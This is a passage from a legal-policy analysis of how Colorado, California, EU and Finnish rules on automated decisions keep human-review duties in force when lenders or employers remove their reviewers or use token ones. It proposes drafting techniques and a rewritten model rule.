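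The directive's scope leaves platforms another way to avoid its requirements. A platform that can't suspend a driver automatically could let its software offer that driver fewer and worse rides until the driver gives up. The rule covers decisions of "equivalent detriment", but it would be hard to prove that a gradual loss of work amounts to a suspension. Article 22 may be more useful, because it applies to any automated decision with a significant effect. The Dutch courts may soon consider a similar issue. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the summons in a collective action against Uber, the foundation Stichting WIE International alleges that the company unlawfully lets an automated system decide which rides drivers are offered and how much they earn from them.

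## How do the newest US state laws treat reviewed and unreviewed outputs?

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado lender that lets software refuse loans by itself will have the same duties as one whose staff rely on the software's score. A lender avoids these duties only if the score made little difference to the decision. California's privacy regulations, which take effect the same day, cover decisions made without real human involvement, so they don't apply to a business with real reviewers. California's SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, forbids employers to discipline or dismiss workers based only on a system's output.

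### What triggers Colorado's law

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, covers technology that uses personal data to compute an output "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. The decision must concern one of seven areas, including jobs, housing, lending and insurance. The output must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

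A deployer that meets these conditions must:

- tell people beforehand that it uses the technology;
- explain the technology's role within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone;
- tell that person, on request, how to correct inaccurate data;
- offer "meaningful human review" of the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable";
- keep records for three years.

The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. This standard is close to the European test of meaningful involvement, but in Colorado it mainly describes the review an applicant can ask for after a decision and doesn't determine whether the law applies.

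### A score that someone saw

A manager who has interviewed a candidate and seen an AI score may not know how much the score mattered, and an outsider is even less likely to know. The legislature therefore allowed the Attorney General to adopt presumptions, and the Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main one, Rule 6.2, which presumes that a score, ranking or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if it was "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process".

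In a hiring example from the rules, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the rest of the review. If the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer has no evidence to rebut it.

According to Staney, the evidence that counts includes whether the person deciding:

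- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and the expertise to conduct their own review.

The imaginary lender's clerk has too little time and information for the review to count. Under Rule B, someone other than the lender had to prove that the clerk did no real work. Colorado puts the burden of proof on the lender, which has the records.

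An employer can also point to decisions that went against the output, but this evidence seems easier to fake. A manager could reverse one recommendation in every hundred at random, and the records would show disagreement without any judgement behind it. Because this is only one kind of evidence among several, it probably wouldn't be enough alone.

Disclosure could also expose token review. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required deployers to tell the person affected what role any human reviewer had. If a lender's clerk approved outputs without examining the cases, an accurate description would tell applicants that nobody had examined theirs.

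### Does the presumption discourage review?

Business groups objected to the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that it would weaken the incentive for human review. The October draft applied the presumption when the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with that output, so a trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as the software would trigger the presumption.

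Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. If a reviewer and a program each get 95% of yes-or-no cases right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree about 90% of the time even if neither influences the other. But a presumption only decides who has to produce evidence, and the employer can do that more easily than a rejected candidate or the Attorney General.

The point about incentives is weaker. An employer with a real reviewer has a chance of showing that the law doesn't apply, and loses that chance by removing the reviewer. The presumption mostly reduces the value of undocumented reviews. As Staney describes the adopted rules, the presumption no longer seems to require consistency with the outcome, and an employer can instead use inconsistency to rebut it.

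### When nobody reads the output

The Colorado General Assembly's definitions cover a lender without any presumption, even if it dismisses its reviewers and the software sends out the refusals. Rule 6.2's presumption, as quoted, would not apply to that lender, because nobody at the company would have reviewed the output.

1. The lender's model computes a score from personal data, and the lender uses that score to "make" the decision.
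2. Refusing a loan is a consequential decision, which the statute defines as a "decision, determination, or action" about someone's access to a service such as lending.
3. The score is the only factor, so it can't be a trivial one.
4. The score affects the outcome, because an applicant with a higher score would have got the loan.

The first step depends mainly on the word "make". In the second, the word "action" leaves little room for the argument from Pintarich's case that there is no decision unless an official reached a conclusion. The presumption helps the Attorney General when a human might have decided for reasons other than the score, but when a system decides alone, there is no human who could have had other reasons.

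Removing people can also end an exclusion. The statute excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. Software that summarises files for a lender's loan officers would lose this exclusion if the lender dismissed the officers and let the software decide.

An earlier proposal was less clear about unread outputs. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible standards in August. One listed the fact that "the decision maker did not view the ADMT output", apparently as evidence against material influence. That makes sense for a manager who never opened the scores, but a company with no human decision-maker might have tried to rely on it. According to Crenshaw, the October draft followed the other standard, which Byte Back (2026), a law blog, had judged easier for businesses to satisfy. Rebutting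 a presumption still would not have taken a fully automated lender outside the statute, because the four steps above don't depend on it.

Crenshaw wanted the rules to exclude "if-then" cut-offs because they involve no discretion, and reported that the October draft already accepted consistently applied hard cut-offs as grounds for rebuttal. Excluding cut-offs makes sense when a hospital's software rejects applicants who lack a nursing licence, because the hospital chose that requirement. It makes much less sense when the cut-off applies to a predicted risk score, because the prediction determines who falls below it. Colorado's statute requires computation and does not mention discretion, so it would probably still cover a fixed points table, even though using one might take the lender outside the EU AI Act.

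### Filters and blind reviews

Some outputs determine what people read, even though no one reads the outputs themselves. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software removes 900, and a recruiter receives the other 100 names in alphabetical order with no scores. Software alone rejected the 900, even if the recruiter considers the other 100 carefully.

The statute covers this because it lists "constraining" among the ways an output can affect a decision. The law firm Fisher Phillips' summary, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, shows that the August draft also applied the presumption to outputs used to screen what the decision-maker sees. The part of the adopted rule that Staney quotes refers only to outputs the deployer reviewed. Without the presumption, the Attorney General would have to prove that the output influenced the decision. That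 should be easy for the 900, because the filter's records show that it removed them.

Material influence is harder to prove when software sorts the cases and humans still decide each one. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group, asked the state to recognise that "automated out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. Suppose a lender's software approves the strong applications and sends the rest to loan officers without a score. The officers decide each case they receive, but they know it failed the software's test, so they already know most of what they would have learned from a score.

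This is the main remaining gap. The lender could argue that nobody reviewed a score and that its officers reached their own conclusions. The Attorney General could answer that the software had classified the applicants, which the statute also lists as a form of influence. The statute excludes "administrative routing", but only if it doesn't materially influence who gets the loan, so whether the exclusion applies depends on the same question of influence.

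Another way to avoid the presumption is useful because it keeps the score from influencing the manager's decision. The presumption covers outputs reviewed "before or during" the decision, so an employer could have its manager decide first and see the score afterwards. If the manager then changes the decision to match the score, the new decision was made with knowledge of the score, and the presumption should apply.

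### Declining to provide a human

The phrase "to the extent commercially reasonable" is a bigger weakness than anything in the trigger. A lender that has dismissed all its reviewers might argue that it can't reasonably hire new ones to answer complaints. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request for human review. If a company accepts the request, it must finish the review within 45 days, and AI "may not assist", according to Staney.

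The lender would usually struggle to argue that human review isn't "commercially reasonable". In the British example, the customers it recovered from 4,000 contested refusals were worth enough to pay for 45 minutes of review per case. If it made very small loans and gained €30 from each recovered customer instead of €300, the reviews would cover their cost only if each took four and a half minutes or less. A court needn't treat "commercially reasonable" as meaning "profitable", but if it did, people seeking the smallest loans would have the weakest claim to a human review.

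The statute also provides that using the technology does not "excuse, justify, or provide a defense to" any legal obligation, so the lender can't answer a discrimination claim by blaming its model. But this doesn't fully close the gap that Diamantis described, because the lender needs no excuse if the claimant can't prove a discriminatory purpose.

### Who will enforce it

Only the Attorney General can enforce Colorado's law, and people affected can't sue under it. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the Attorney General can act, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff time, the office can't check many companies' claims about how long their reviewers spend on a case. The presumption helps because it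 lets the office demand evidence from the company.

Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the AI company xAI sued in April over the law that SB 26-189 replaced, and that the Attorney General can't currently enforce SB 26-189. Staney reports that this suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. If it is still in place on 1 January, deployers' duties will take effect then, but nobody will be able to enforce them until it ends.

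### California's limits on automatic dismissal

California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, limits how employers may use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. An employer's duties under the act depend on how much it relies on the system.

- If it relies solely on the system, it breaks the law.
- If it relies primarily on the system, a human must corroborate the output.
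- If the system plays a smaller part, neither rule applies.

An employer that lets the system dismiss workers without a manager's involvement therefore breaches the first rule. The duty still applies when no person is involved, as it does under the clinician-review laws for health insurers. In California after July 2027, an employer that used the defence Amazon's lawyer offered in Baltimore, that supervisors had no input into a dismissal, would come close to admitting a breach if the Act covered its system.

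To corroborate something ordinarily means to confirm it with evidence from another source, so a manager who only rereads the score and agrees with it has not corroborated it. SB 7, an earlier version that Newsom vetoed in 2025, was more explicit about the sources. It would have required a human reviewer to examine the output and compile other relevant information, such as supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work and witness interviews. Under the ordinary meaning of "corroborate", SB 947 should require something similar, such as asking a supervisor whether the worker was really away from the station.

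Corroboration is harder when the other evidence comes from the same system. Suppose software issues six warnings for low productivity and then recommends dismissal. A manager who checks the personnel file will find six warnings that support the recommendation. But if a faulty scanner caused all the warnings, the file repeats the same error. The manager would need evidence from outside the system, such as the scanner's maintenance record or the worker's account.

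Real corroboration of dismissals is fairly cheap. A warehouse that dismisses 300 workers a year and spends an hour checking each dismissal, at $40 an hour, pays $12,000. Checking warnings costs more because there are more of them. If the same warehouse has 3,000 workers who each get four automated warnings a year, spending 15 minutes on each warning costs $120,000. If warnings count as discipline, managers are more likely to approve a warning without checking it than a dismissal, though a later dismissal may depend on those warnings.

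The word "primarily" is the weakest point of California's Act, because an employer can avoid the duty to corroborate by claiming that a manager's judgement mattered more than the system's output. Colorado has a much lower threshold and presumes that an output mattered once somebody has seen it. California has no similar presumption, so a worker or regulator would normally have to show what the manager relied on.

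### California's privacy regulations

California's privacy regulations work more like Rule B, because a lack of human involvement triggers them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply when a business uses technology to replace or "substantially replace" human decisions in areas such as employment, housing and lending. Substantially replacing a human means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For there to be human involvement, a reviewer must:

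- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A clerk who only clicks to approve the output doesn't meet the second part of the test, so the regulations' duties still apply to the business. It must tell people beforehand how it uses the technology and what role any human plays. With some exceptions, it must also let them opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

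The regulations exclude many deployers for reasons unrelated to human review. They cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, whereas Colorado's law applies regardless of size. Even if the imaginary lender were large enough, it might fall outside the regulations because California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law.

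The technology industry group CCIA (2026) wanted Colorado to tighten its threshold and cited California's as a comparison. California's approach gives businesses a clearer incentive to conduct real reviews, but a reviewer can meet all three parts of the test and still rely heavily on a score. An applicant refused this way would get no notice under California's regulations, but would get one in Colorado unless the company could rebut the presumption.

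The two California rules also start six months apart. From January to June 2027, a large employer can probably dismiss workers automatically if it gives the notices and offers an opt-out or an appeal. From July, SB 947 forbids the employer to rely solely on an automated system, even with those safeguards.

For an employer that uses a score when it dismisses workers, the three laws compare as follows.

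| Law | Do duties apply with a real reviewer? | With a token reviewer? | With no reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes, unless the employer shows that the score did not materially influence the decision | Yes, and the employer has little evidence to rebut the presumption | Yes, under the statute's own definitions, without the presumption |
| California SB 947 | Yes if the employer relies primarily on the score, and the reviewer meets the duty by corroborating it | Yes, and the employer is in breach if it relies solely or primarily on the score | Yes, and the employer is in breach |
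| California privacy regulations | No | Yes, though the employer may claim that the reviewer was really involved | Yes |

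## Which drafting choices keep a duty alive when the human is removed?

A duty still applies after a deployer removes its human reviewers if the trigger is something the deployer can't remove, such as the refusal of a loan. If the rule also requires a person, it has to describe the work that person must do, or a token reviewer will satisfy it. Drafters have at least nine techniques for keeping a duty in force, but the imaginary lender could evade any one of them used alone. The model clauses in this section are invented, but there are three real precedents in American and Finnish law.

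### Trigger the duty by its effect

> This Act applies to every refusal of credit to an individual.

Rule C ties the duty to the refusal, so the lender can't avoid it by hiring or dismissing reviewers. A drafter can instead tie the duty to the system's purpose, as the EU AI Act does. The lender then knows its duties before the first application arrives, but a provider can reword a statement of purpose more easily than a lender can hide a refusal.

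The lender can best avoid the clause by no longer issuing refusals. It could leave weak applications unanswered, offer loans at 60% interest, or put a "check your chances" tool on its website that discourages people from applying. Regulation B already generally treats the expensive offer as a refusal unless the applicant accepts it. A drafter can add that 30 days without a reply also counts as a refusal. The website tool is harder to address because the people it discourages never apply.

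The clause also covers a village credit union whose manager turns down 20 people a year by hand, so it may regulate more than intended.

### State that a person's absence changes nothing

> This duty applies whether or not a natural person takes part in the decision.

These words stop a court from assuming that verbs like "decide" and "consider" need a human subject. They are easy to add, and they keep the duty in force whether the system acts alone or a clerk clicks "approve".

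These drafting choices only help with a duty that a company or its software can perform. They would achieve nothing in the original Rule A, which requires training for "anyone who reviews a refusal", because the lender would have nobody to train. They also don't supply a state of mind. If a statute applies when a lender "intends" something, the lender can accept that no person has to take part and still argue that nobody intended anything.

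### Contracts that nobody read

This problem arose in American contract law in the 1990s, when companies' computers were already ordering parts from each other. A contract needs two parties who intend to agree, and nobody had read these orders. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that almost every US state has enacted. Under section 14, two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* uses the same words.

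The Act and its drafters' official comments reach this result in three steps.

1. A program is a tool. It has no will of its own, so whoever uses it is generally responsible for what it does.
2. Under section 9, a record belongs to a person if it resulted from that person's act, and a program's acts count as its user's. If a company's computer orders stock when supplies run low, the company has placed the order.
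3. The intention to make a contract "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

The third step makes an earlier intention sufficient. In Pintarich's case, the majority wanted evidence that an official had reached a conclusion about the interest. Under the Act, it is enough that someone set up the program and used it to make contracts. If the lender's software offers an applicant a loan at 3% and the applicant accepts online, the lender can't escape the contract by proving that no employee saw the offer. It could still argue that the rate was a mistake, because the Act doesn't change the ordinary law of mistake.

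Adding a reviewer doesn't help the lender either. In the drafters' example, a carmaker's computer sends orders to a supplier. If the supplier's staff review each order, only the carmaker's side is automated, but the Act still covers the whole transaction.

One right in the Act does depend on automation. Under section 10, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a program, such as ordering 1,000 items instead of 100, can cancel if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. A seller can't remove this right by contract but can avoid it by adding a confirmation screen. The drafters hoped sellers would do this, so the rule serves its purpose even when sellers avoid it.

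The Act's aim was easier to achieve than that of a law on loan refusals, because businesses wanted their automated contracts to be binding. Its account of intention also wouldn't help the applicant refused by the biased loan model, because an intention that "flows from the programing" of that model would be innocent.

### Attribute the output to the deployer

> A decision that a system issues in a deployer's name or for its benefit is the deployer's own decision.

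Australia uses attribution rules like this for government computers. The clause names someone who owes the duty, and it applies in the same way whether or not a clerk is involved. Without the words "for its benefit", the lender could avoid the duty by paying a scoring agency to send refusals in the agency's name.

A small deployer may find the clause expensive, because the deployer has to answer for faults in software it couldn't have inspected. It would want the provider to promise to cover the cost. The clause also attributes only the decision to the deployer, so a lender could accept that the refusal was its own and still deny any discriminatory purpose.

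### California's ban on blaming the AI

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral at full fare and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses cited the case in *AB 316* (2025) to explain why California should ban this defence, although it knew of no defendant who had won with it.

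The ban took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, it bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" alleged by the plaintiff.

As introduced in January 2025, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) covered only those who developed or used AI and did not mention other defences. The technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might exclude all evidence about how a system behaved, even evidence that someone else was at fault. The final text also covers companies that modify AI, such as a lender that retrains a provider's model, and lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame. The Assembly approved it by 78 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025).

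The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The ban removes a defence but doesn't help a claimant prove a case, so the applicant refused by the biased model still has no proof of a discriminatory purpose. In a negligence case, the lender can't argue that its model acted alone, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. This argument is similar, but it at least raises the question of how the lender tested the model.

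The evidence about blame also suggests why a company might keep a token reviewer. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that a person in the loop can shield an AI system's creator from liability. For example, a provider could tell a court that the lender's clerk should have caught the error. The clerk gives the lender less protection, because the law normally attributes an employee's carelessness to the employer. Tschider proposes a statute that would move liability to the people "outside the loop" who design, test and govern the system.

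The ban costs careful deployers little. The main expense may be more lawsuits. The state senate's appropriations committee estimated the staff cost of a day in court at about $10,500.

### Reserve some decisions for people

> Only a natural person may refuse a mortgage application.

If the law requires human review of a class of decisions, a lender that removes its reviewers breaks the law, whereas under Rule A it only escaped a duty. California's rules on health insurers and the EU's Platform Work Directive impose this kind of requirement, and Finnish Customs never automates sanctions against a customer. Limiting the requirement to certain decisions reduces its cost. If 5,000 of the lender's 100,000 refusals are for mortgages, ten-minute reviews of those cost about €33,000 a year, compared with €667,000 for reviewing every refusal.

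Like the Platform Work Directive, this clause allows token review because it doesn't describe what the person does. A drafter can fix this by writing "a natural person who has examined the application". The lender might also steer people who want to improve their homes towards unsecured loans, which its software can still refuse.

### Replace "knows" with "should know"

> A lender is taken to know whatever its systems have flagged and whatever reasonable testing would have shown.

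Under this clause, a lender that never tests its model for racial disparities is in the same position as one that tests it and ignores the result. Having a clerk click to approve the model's decisions doesn't protect the lender, because it doesn't change what proper testing would have found.

Testing can be difficult as well as expensive. Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, except for some loans, such as mortgages. Otherwise, a lender testing for racial bias has to estimate race from names and addresses. A duty to know could also lead chatbot companies to monitor everyone's conversations more closely.

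The lender would probably argue that testing isn't reasonable because its competitors don't test either. A legislature can block this argument by specifying the test, such as an annual comparison of refusal rates between groups. The clause also helps only with rules about knowledge, not with rules about purpose.

### Make full automation more expensive

> A lender that refuses an application without meaningful human review must tell the applicant so and let them contest the refusal.

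This is Rule B, which keeps human reviewers in place only if the extra duties on full automation cost enough. On the figures used for British law, they would have to cost more than €4.34 per refusal to make full automation less attractive than ten-minute reviews.

The more it costs a lender to comply, the more tempting token review becomes. It helps to require that review be "meaningful" and to make the lender prove that its review was real, as Colorado does with its presumption. Without both, a stricter duty may lead lenders to hire more clerks without increasing actual review.

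### Give applicants a person on request

> An applicant may require a person with authority to grant the loan to decide the application again within 14 days.

The applicant's request now triggers the duty. The lender can't remove this trigger, and it works the same way whether software, a clerk or a careful reviewer made the first decision.

The lender can still discourage requests for review, and it has a reason to if its loans are so small that the income from recovered customers doesn't cover the cost of the reviews. The law should therefore require the refusal letter to mention the right to request a review prominently. The second decision can also be a token one, so the clause should describe the reviewer's work just as any other clause requiring human review should.

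### Name the official who chose to automate

> Before a system issues refusals that nobody reviews, a named director must approve its use in a published decision and answer for that decision.

Finland has applied this technique to public authorities since May 2023. Its constitution makes officials personally accountable, so someone harmed by an official's unlawful act can seek the official's prosecution as well as damages. The use of software had made it unclear which official was accountable. According to a committee report of the Eduskunta, Finland's parliament, two official watchdogs had also found that the tax and benefits agencies' automated procedures lacked the necessary legal basis.

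The Finnish solution makes officials answer for the system when nobody has handled the individual case. Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), the amending Act, requires an authority to do the following:

- document who is responsible for each task, and how the system's rules ensure fair treatment, proper investigation and adequate reasons;
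- name the person who checked that those rules are lawful;
- appoint someone to be responsible for quality before launch, and someone to be responsible for monitoring and errors afterwards;
- make a formal "deployment decision" before the system starts, naming the decision-maker and giving reasons, and publish it online;
- make a new deployment decision if a change means that the conditions for automation need another assessment;
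- be able to show, for at least five years, which rules decided a case and at which stages a person took part.

The rules on officials' criminal liability apply to public employees who carry out these tasks, even if they are not civil servants. Authorities had 18 months to make a deployment decision for any older system they wanted to keep using, with no permanent exemption like the one in the EU AI Act.

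A separate law lets authorities automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgement, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. People must write the system's rules in advance, which excludes machine learning. TemaNord (2024), a Nordic report on digital administration, links this limit to accountability, because officials can answer for a system only if they know how it works. The person affected must be told that the decision was automated and must normally be able to ask the authority to correct it.

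*Automated decision-making* (2024) is one of these deployment decisions. In it, the KEHA Centre, a state agency, approved a system that issues statements used in deciding unemployment benefit. The decision names the head of unit who proposed it and the director who approved it. If a jobseeker volunteers an explanation, the case goes to an official. A jobseeker can contest a result, but nobody can appeal against the deployment decision itself.

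The Finnish rules work well against removing the human, because an authority that removes its officials from decisions without a deployment decision acts unlawfully. They are weaker against token review, because a decision counts as automated only if the system makes it "without being reviewed and approved by a natural person". The Finnish Patent and Registration Office, PRH, explains that the rules don't cover cases where its system drafts a decision for the officer in charge. An authority could therefore avoid the rules by using machine learning for the draft and having an official approve it in three seconds. But that official is personally accountable for every approval, which is a good reason to read the draft. A clerk at a private lender has no comparable reason, so a similar law for companies would need its own penalties.

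Finding one person to blame can also be difficult. TemaNord notes that several people may contribute to a fault, while Finnish law holds neither officials jointly accountable nor the authority accountable as a whole. A lender could exploit a similar rule by making a junior director with no real choice sign the decision. The clause should name the person who controls the budget for reviewers.

### Forbid avoidance directly

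> If a duty would lapse because a deployer reduces human review, the duty continues as if the reviewers had stayed, unless the deployer shows that it would have made the same change without the duty. Before reducing review, the deployer must record its reasons and the effect on each of its duties.

Tax law has the longest experience with anti-avoidance clauses. Britain's general anti-abuse rule, from 2013, applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably consider reasonable. A similar test for automation would catch almost no one, because saving wages is a reasonable business aim. Australia's tax rule is a better model because it allows the taxpayer's purpose to be inferred from outside evidence, such as the timing of the scheme and how it worked, without an admission.

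The model clause goes further by making the deployer prove that it would have dismissed its reviewers even without the rule. The lender can't prove this, because without Rule A it would have kept them for one-minute glances, which are profitable. It must therefore keep providing ten-minute reviews by trained staff. If wages rose until even a one-minute glance lost money, the lender could prove that it would have dismissed the reviewers anyway, and the duty would lapse.

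The record provides the evidence that most suspected cases of avoidance lack, though lawyers would soon learn to write one that mentions only wages and accuracy. If "reduces" includes cutting the time per case, the clause also applies to a lender that keeps its reviewers but tells them to work faster.

An anti-avoidance clause does not cover a new lender that never employed reviewers, because such a lender has nobody to remove. Established firms would have to keep their reviewers while new competitors operated without any, which is unfair and would weaken the rule as those competitors grew. The clause is therefore better used to supplement a good trigger for the duty than to replace one.

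### Rule A, rewritten

A version of Rule A that survives both removal and token review could read as follows.

> 1. This rule applies to every refusal of credit to an individual, whether or not a human takes part. Silence for 30 days counts as a refusal.
> 2. Before refusing, the lender must have a trained person with authority to grant the loan examine the application, including relevant information that its software did not use.
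> 3. That person must have enough time for the case and must record what they examined and why they refused.
> 4. If an applicant disputes a refusal and the lender cannot prove that this examination took place, the lender must pay the applicant €400 and examine the application within 14 days.
> 5. Every year, the regulator must add applications that deserve approval to the reviewers' work and publish how many of these the reviewers correctly identify.
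> 6. A named director must approve the staffing of this work, and any later reduction, in a published decision.

The most important change is to what triggers the duty. The old rule applied only once somebody reviewed a refusal, so the lender could escape it by dismissing its reviewers. The new rule applies from the refusal itself and requires the lender to provide a reviewer, so a lender that dismissed them all would breach it 100,000 times a year.

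The second clause describes the examination because the word "review" could be read to include a mere click. A reviewer who sees only the credit score does not satisfy the clause, and neither does one who can delay a letter but can't grant the loan.

The ten-minute minimum is gone because a reviewer can satisfy it by leaving a file open, and some cases need less time. It also made the work unprofitable. Reviews averaging four and a half minutes would cover their cost if they caught the same 1,000 errors.

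The €400 payment is meant to make clicking unprofitable. If the lender uses a clerk, 4% of applicants dispute their refusals, and one in ten disputed refusals turns out to be wrong, clicking costs more than ten-minute reviews once the payment exceeds about €108. If only 1% of applicants dispute, the threshold rises to about €380. A lender with good records does not owe the payment.

Records alone are not enough, because software can now write a plausible, individual reason for every refusal in seconds. The annual test is harder to fake, since a clerk who clicks "approve" on every refusal catches none of the planted errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are easy to use but may not show that oversight works, and experiments, which can show it but take a lot of expertise.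 It suggests that regulators could combine the two. The planted applications are a fairly cheap experiment, since reviewing 200 of them at ten minutes each costs the lender about €1,300. The regulator chooses them because the lender would choose easy ones.

The sixth clause is borrowed from Finland. It prevents a gradual reduction in staff that nobody decided on, and it creates a record of the reasons.

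If reviews still take ten minutes, the new rule costs the lender €367,000 a year, which it can't lawfully avoid while it keeps refusing people. If it grants 200,000 loans a year, it could recover the money by charging each borrower less than €2 more. It could also discourage weak applicants from applying, which the rule doesn't prevent.

### Combinations that conflict

Some of these techniques interfere with each other. For example, an attribution rule can undermine stricter duties for fully automated decisions. If the law treats a program's refusal of a loan as the decision of a named director, the lender could argue that a person made the decision and that the duties for automated decisions don't apply. Drafters can prevent this by specifying in one sentence that attribution does not count as human involvement.

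A ban on automatic refusals also fits badly with a rule that only requires notice of them. If the rewritten Rule A stood beside Rule B, the lender might claim that it could either review a refusal or give notice that nobody had reviewed it. The legislature should choose one rule, or apply the ban to mortgages and the notice requirement to everything else.

A law can be too harsh if it makes a named official responsible and also treats that official as knowing whatever the company should have known. A director who could be prosecuted on that basis may refuse to sign anything, and the company may then appoint someone with less to lose. It would be fairer to hold the company responsible for what it should have known and the director only for what they approved.

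### The burden on trivial software

The usual objection to broad triggers is that they cover software nobody is worried about. If a law required a ten-minute review of every automated decision that affects someone, a shop whose spam filter blocks 1,000 messages a day would need about 167 hours of review daily.

This is a good objection to a broad trigger only when the duty is expensive. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* covers even the simplest ordering program and burdens hardly anyone. AB 316 covers everyone who uses AI, but it matters only to those who end up in court. A duty to keep a log could apply almost as widely, but the rewritten Rule A needs a much narrower trigger because it costs €6.67 per refusal.

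The limits should depend on facts the lender can't easily change. A lender could qualify for an exemption for simple software by switching to a fixed points table, or for one for small companies by splitting into several. If the law exempted loans under €500, it could offer three loans of €450 instead of one of €1,350. Exempting decisions that a person has reviewed would be worst, because the duty would again depend on human involvement. A limit based on how seriously the decision affects the applicant is the hardest to manipulate, though it leaves some uncertainty about which effects are serious enough.

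| Technique | Against removal | Against token review | What the lender might try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger by effect or purpose | Strong | Strong | Leave applications unanswered or discourage them |
| "Whether or not a natural person takes part" | Strong, if software can perform the duty | Strong, if software can perform the duty | Argue that nobody had the required state of mind |
| Attribution to the deployer | Strong for duties about decisions | Strong for duties about decisions | Deny any unlawful purpose |
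| Decisions reserved for people | Strong, because removal is a breach | Weak, unless the clause describes the work | Move customers to other types of loan |
| Constructive knowledge | Strong for rules about knowledge | Strong for rules about knowledge | Argue that no reasonable lender runs tests |
| Stricter duties for full automation | Moderate, because removal costs more | Weak, unless the lender must prove real review | Hire a clerk and call the review meaningful |
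| Human review on request | Moderate, because only those who ask get a person | Moderate, because the second review may also be a token one | Make the right hard to find |
| Named official | Strong, because removal needs a signed decision | Weak, unless approvers are personally accountable | Keep a nominal approver, or a powerless signatory |
| Anti-avoidance clause | Moderate, because the lender may prove another reason | Moderate, if it covers cuts in review time | Start a new company that never had reviewers |

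## When is a required human reviewer worth having?

The rewritten Rule A costs the lender €367,000 a year because a person has to examine every refusal. These reviews protect applicants only if the reviewers correct more mistakes than they add, and the evidence on this is mixed. People often accept software's wrong outputs and overrule its right ones, but in some experiments people working with software did better than either did alone. The result depends largely on how good the software is, what the reviewer can see and whether the reviewer is free to disagree.

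### Forty-one policies that rely on people

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Of these, 20 restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green's first finding is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were right three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

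The second finding is that oversight policies make poor systems look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigators. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Some of this evidence can be interpreted differently. A judge who detains more people than a tool recommends may be considering something the tool ignores, such as a threat to a witness. Green also mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

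Green wants governments to require an agency to justify a system in writing before using it, not simply to remove the reviewers. The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and test whether people can oversee it, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Finland's published deployment decisions resemble this written justification, but the Finnish authority approves its own system.

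Green accepts that software could decide mostly or entirely alone if a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, and warns that too much human involvement in such cases could make the results worse. Under this proposal, only people should decide if a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy.

### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

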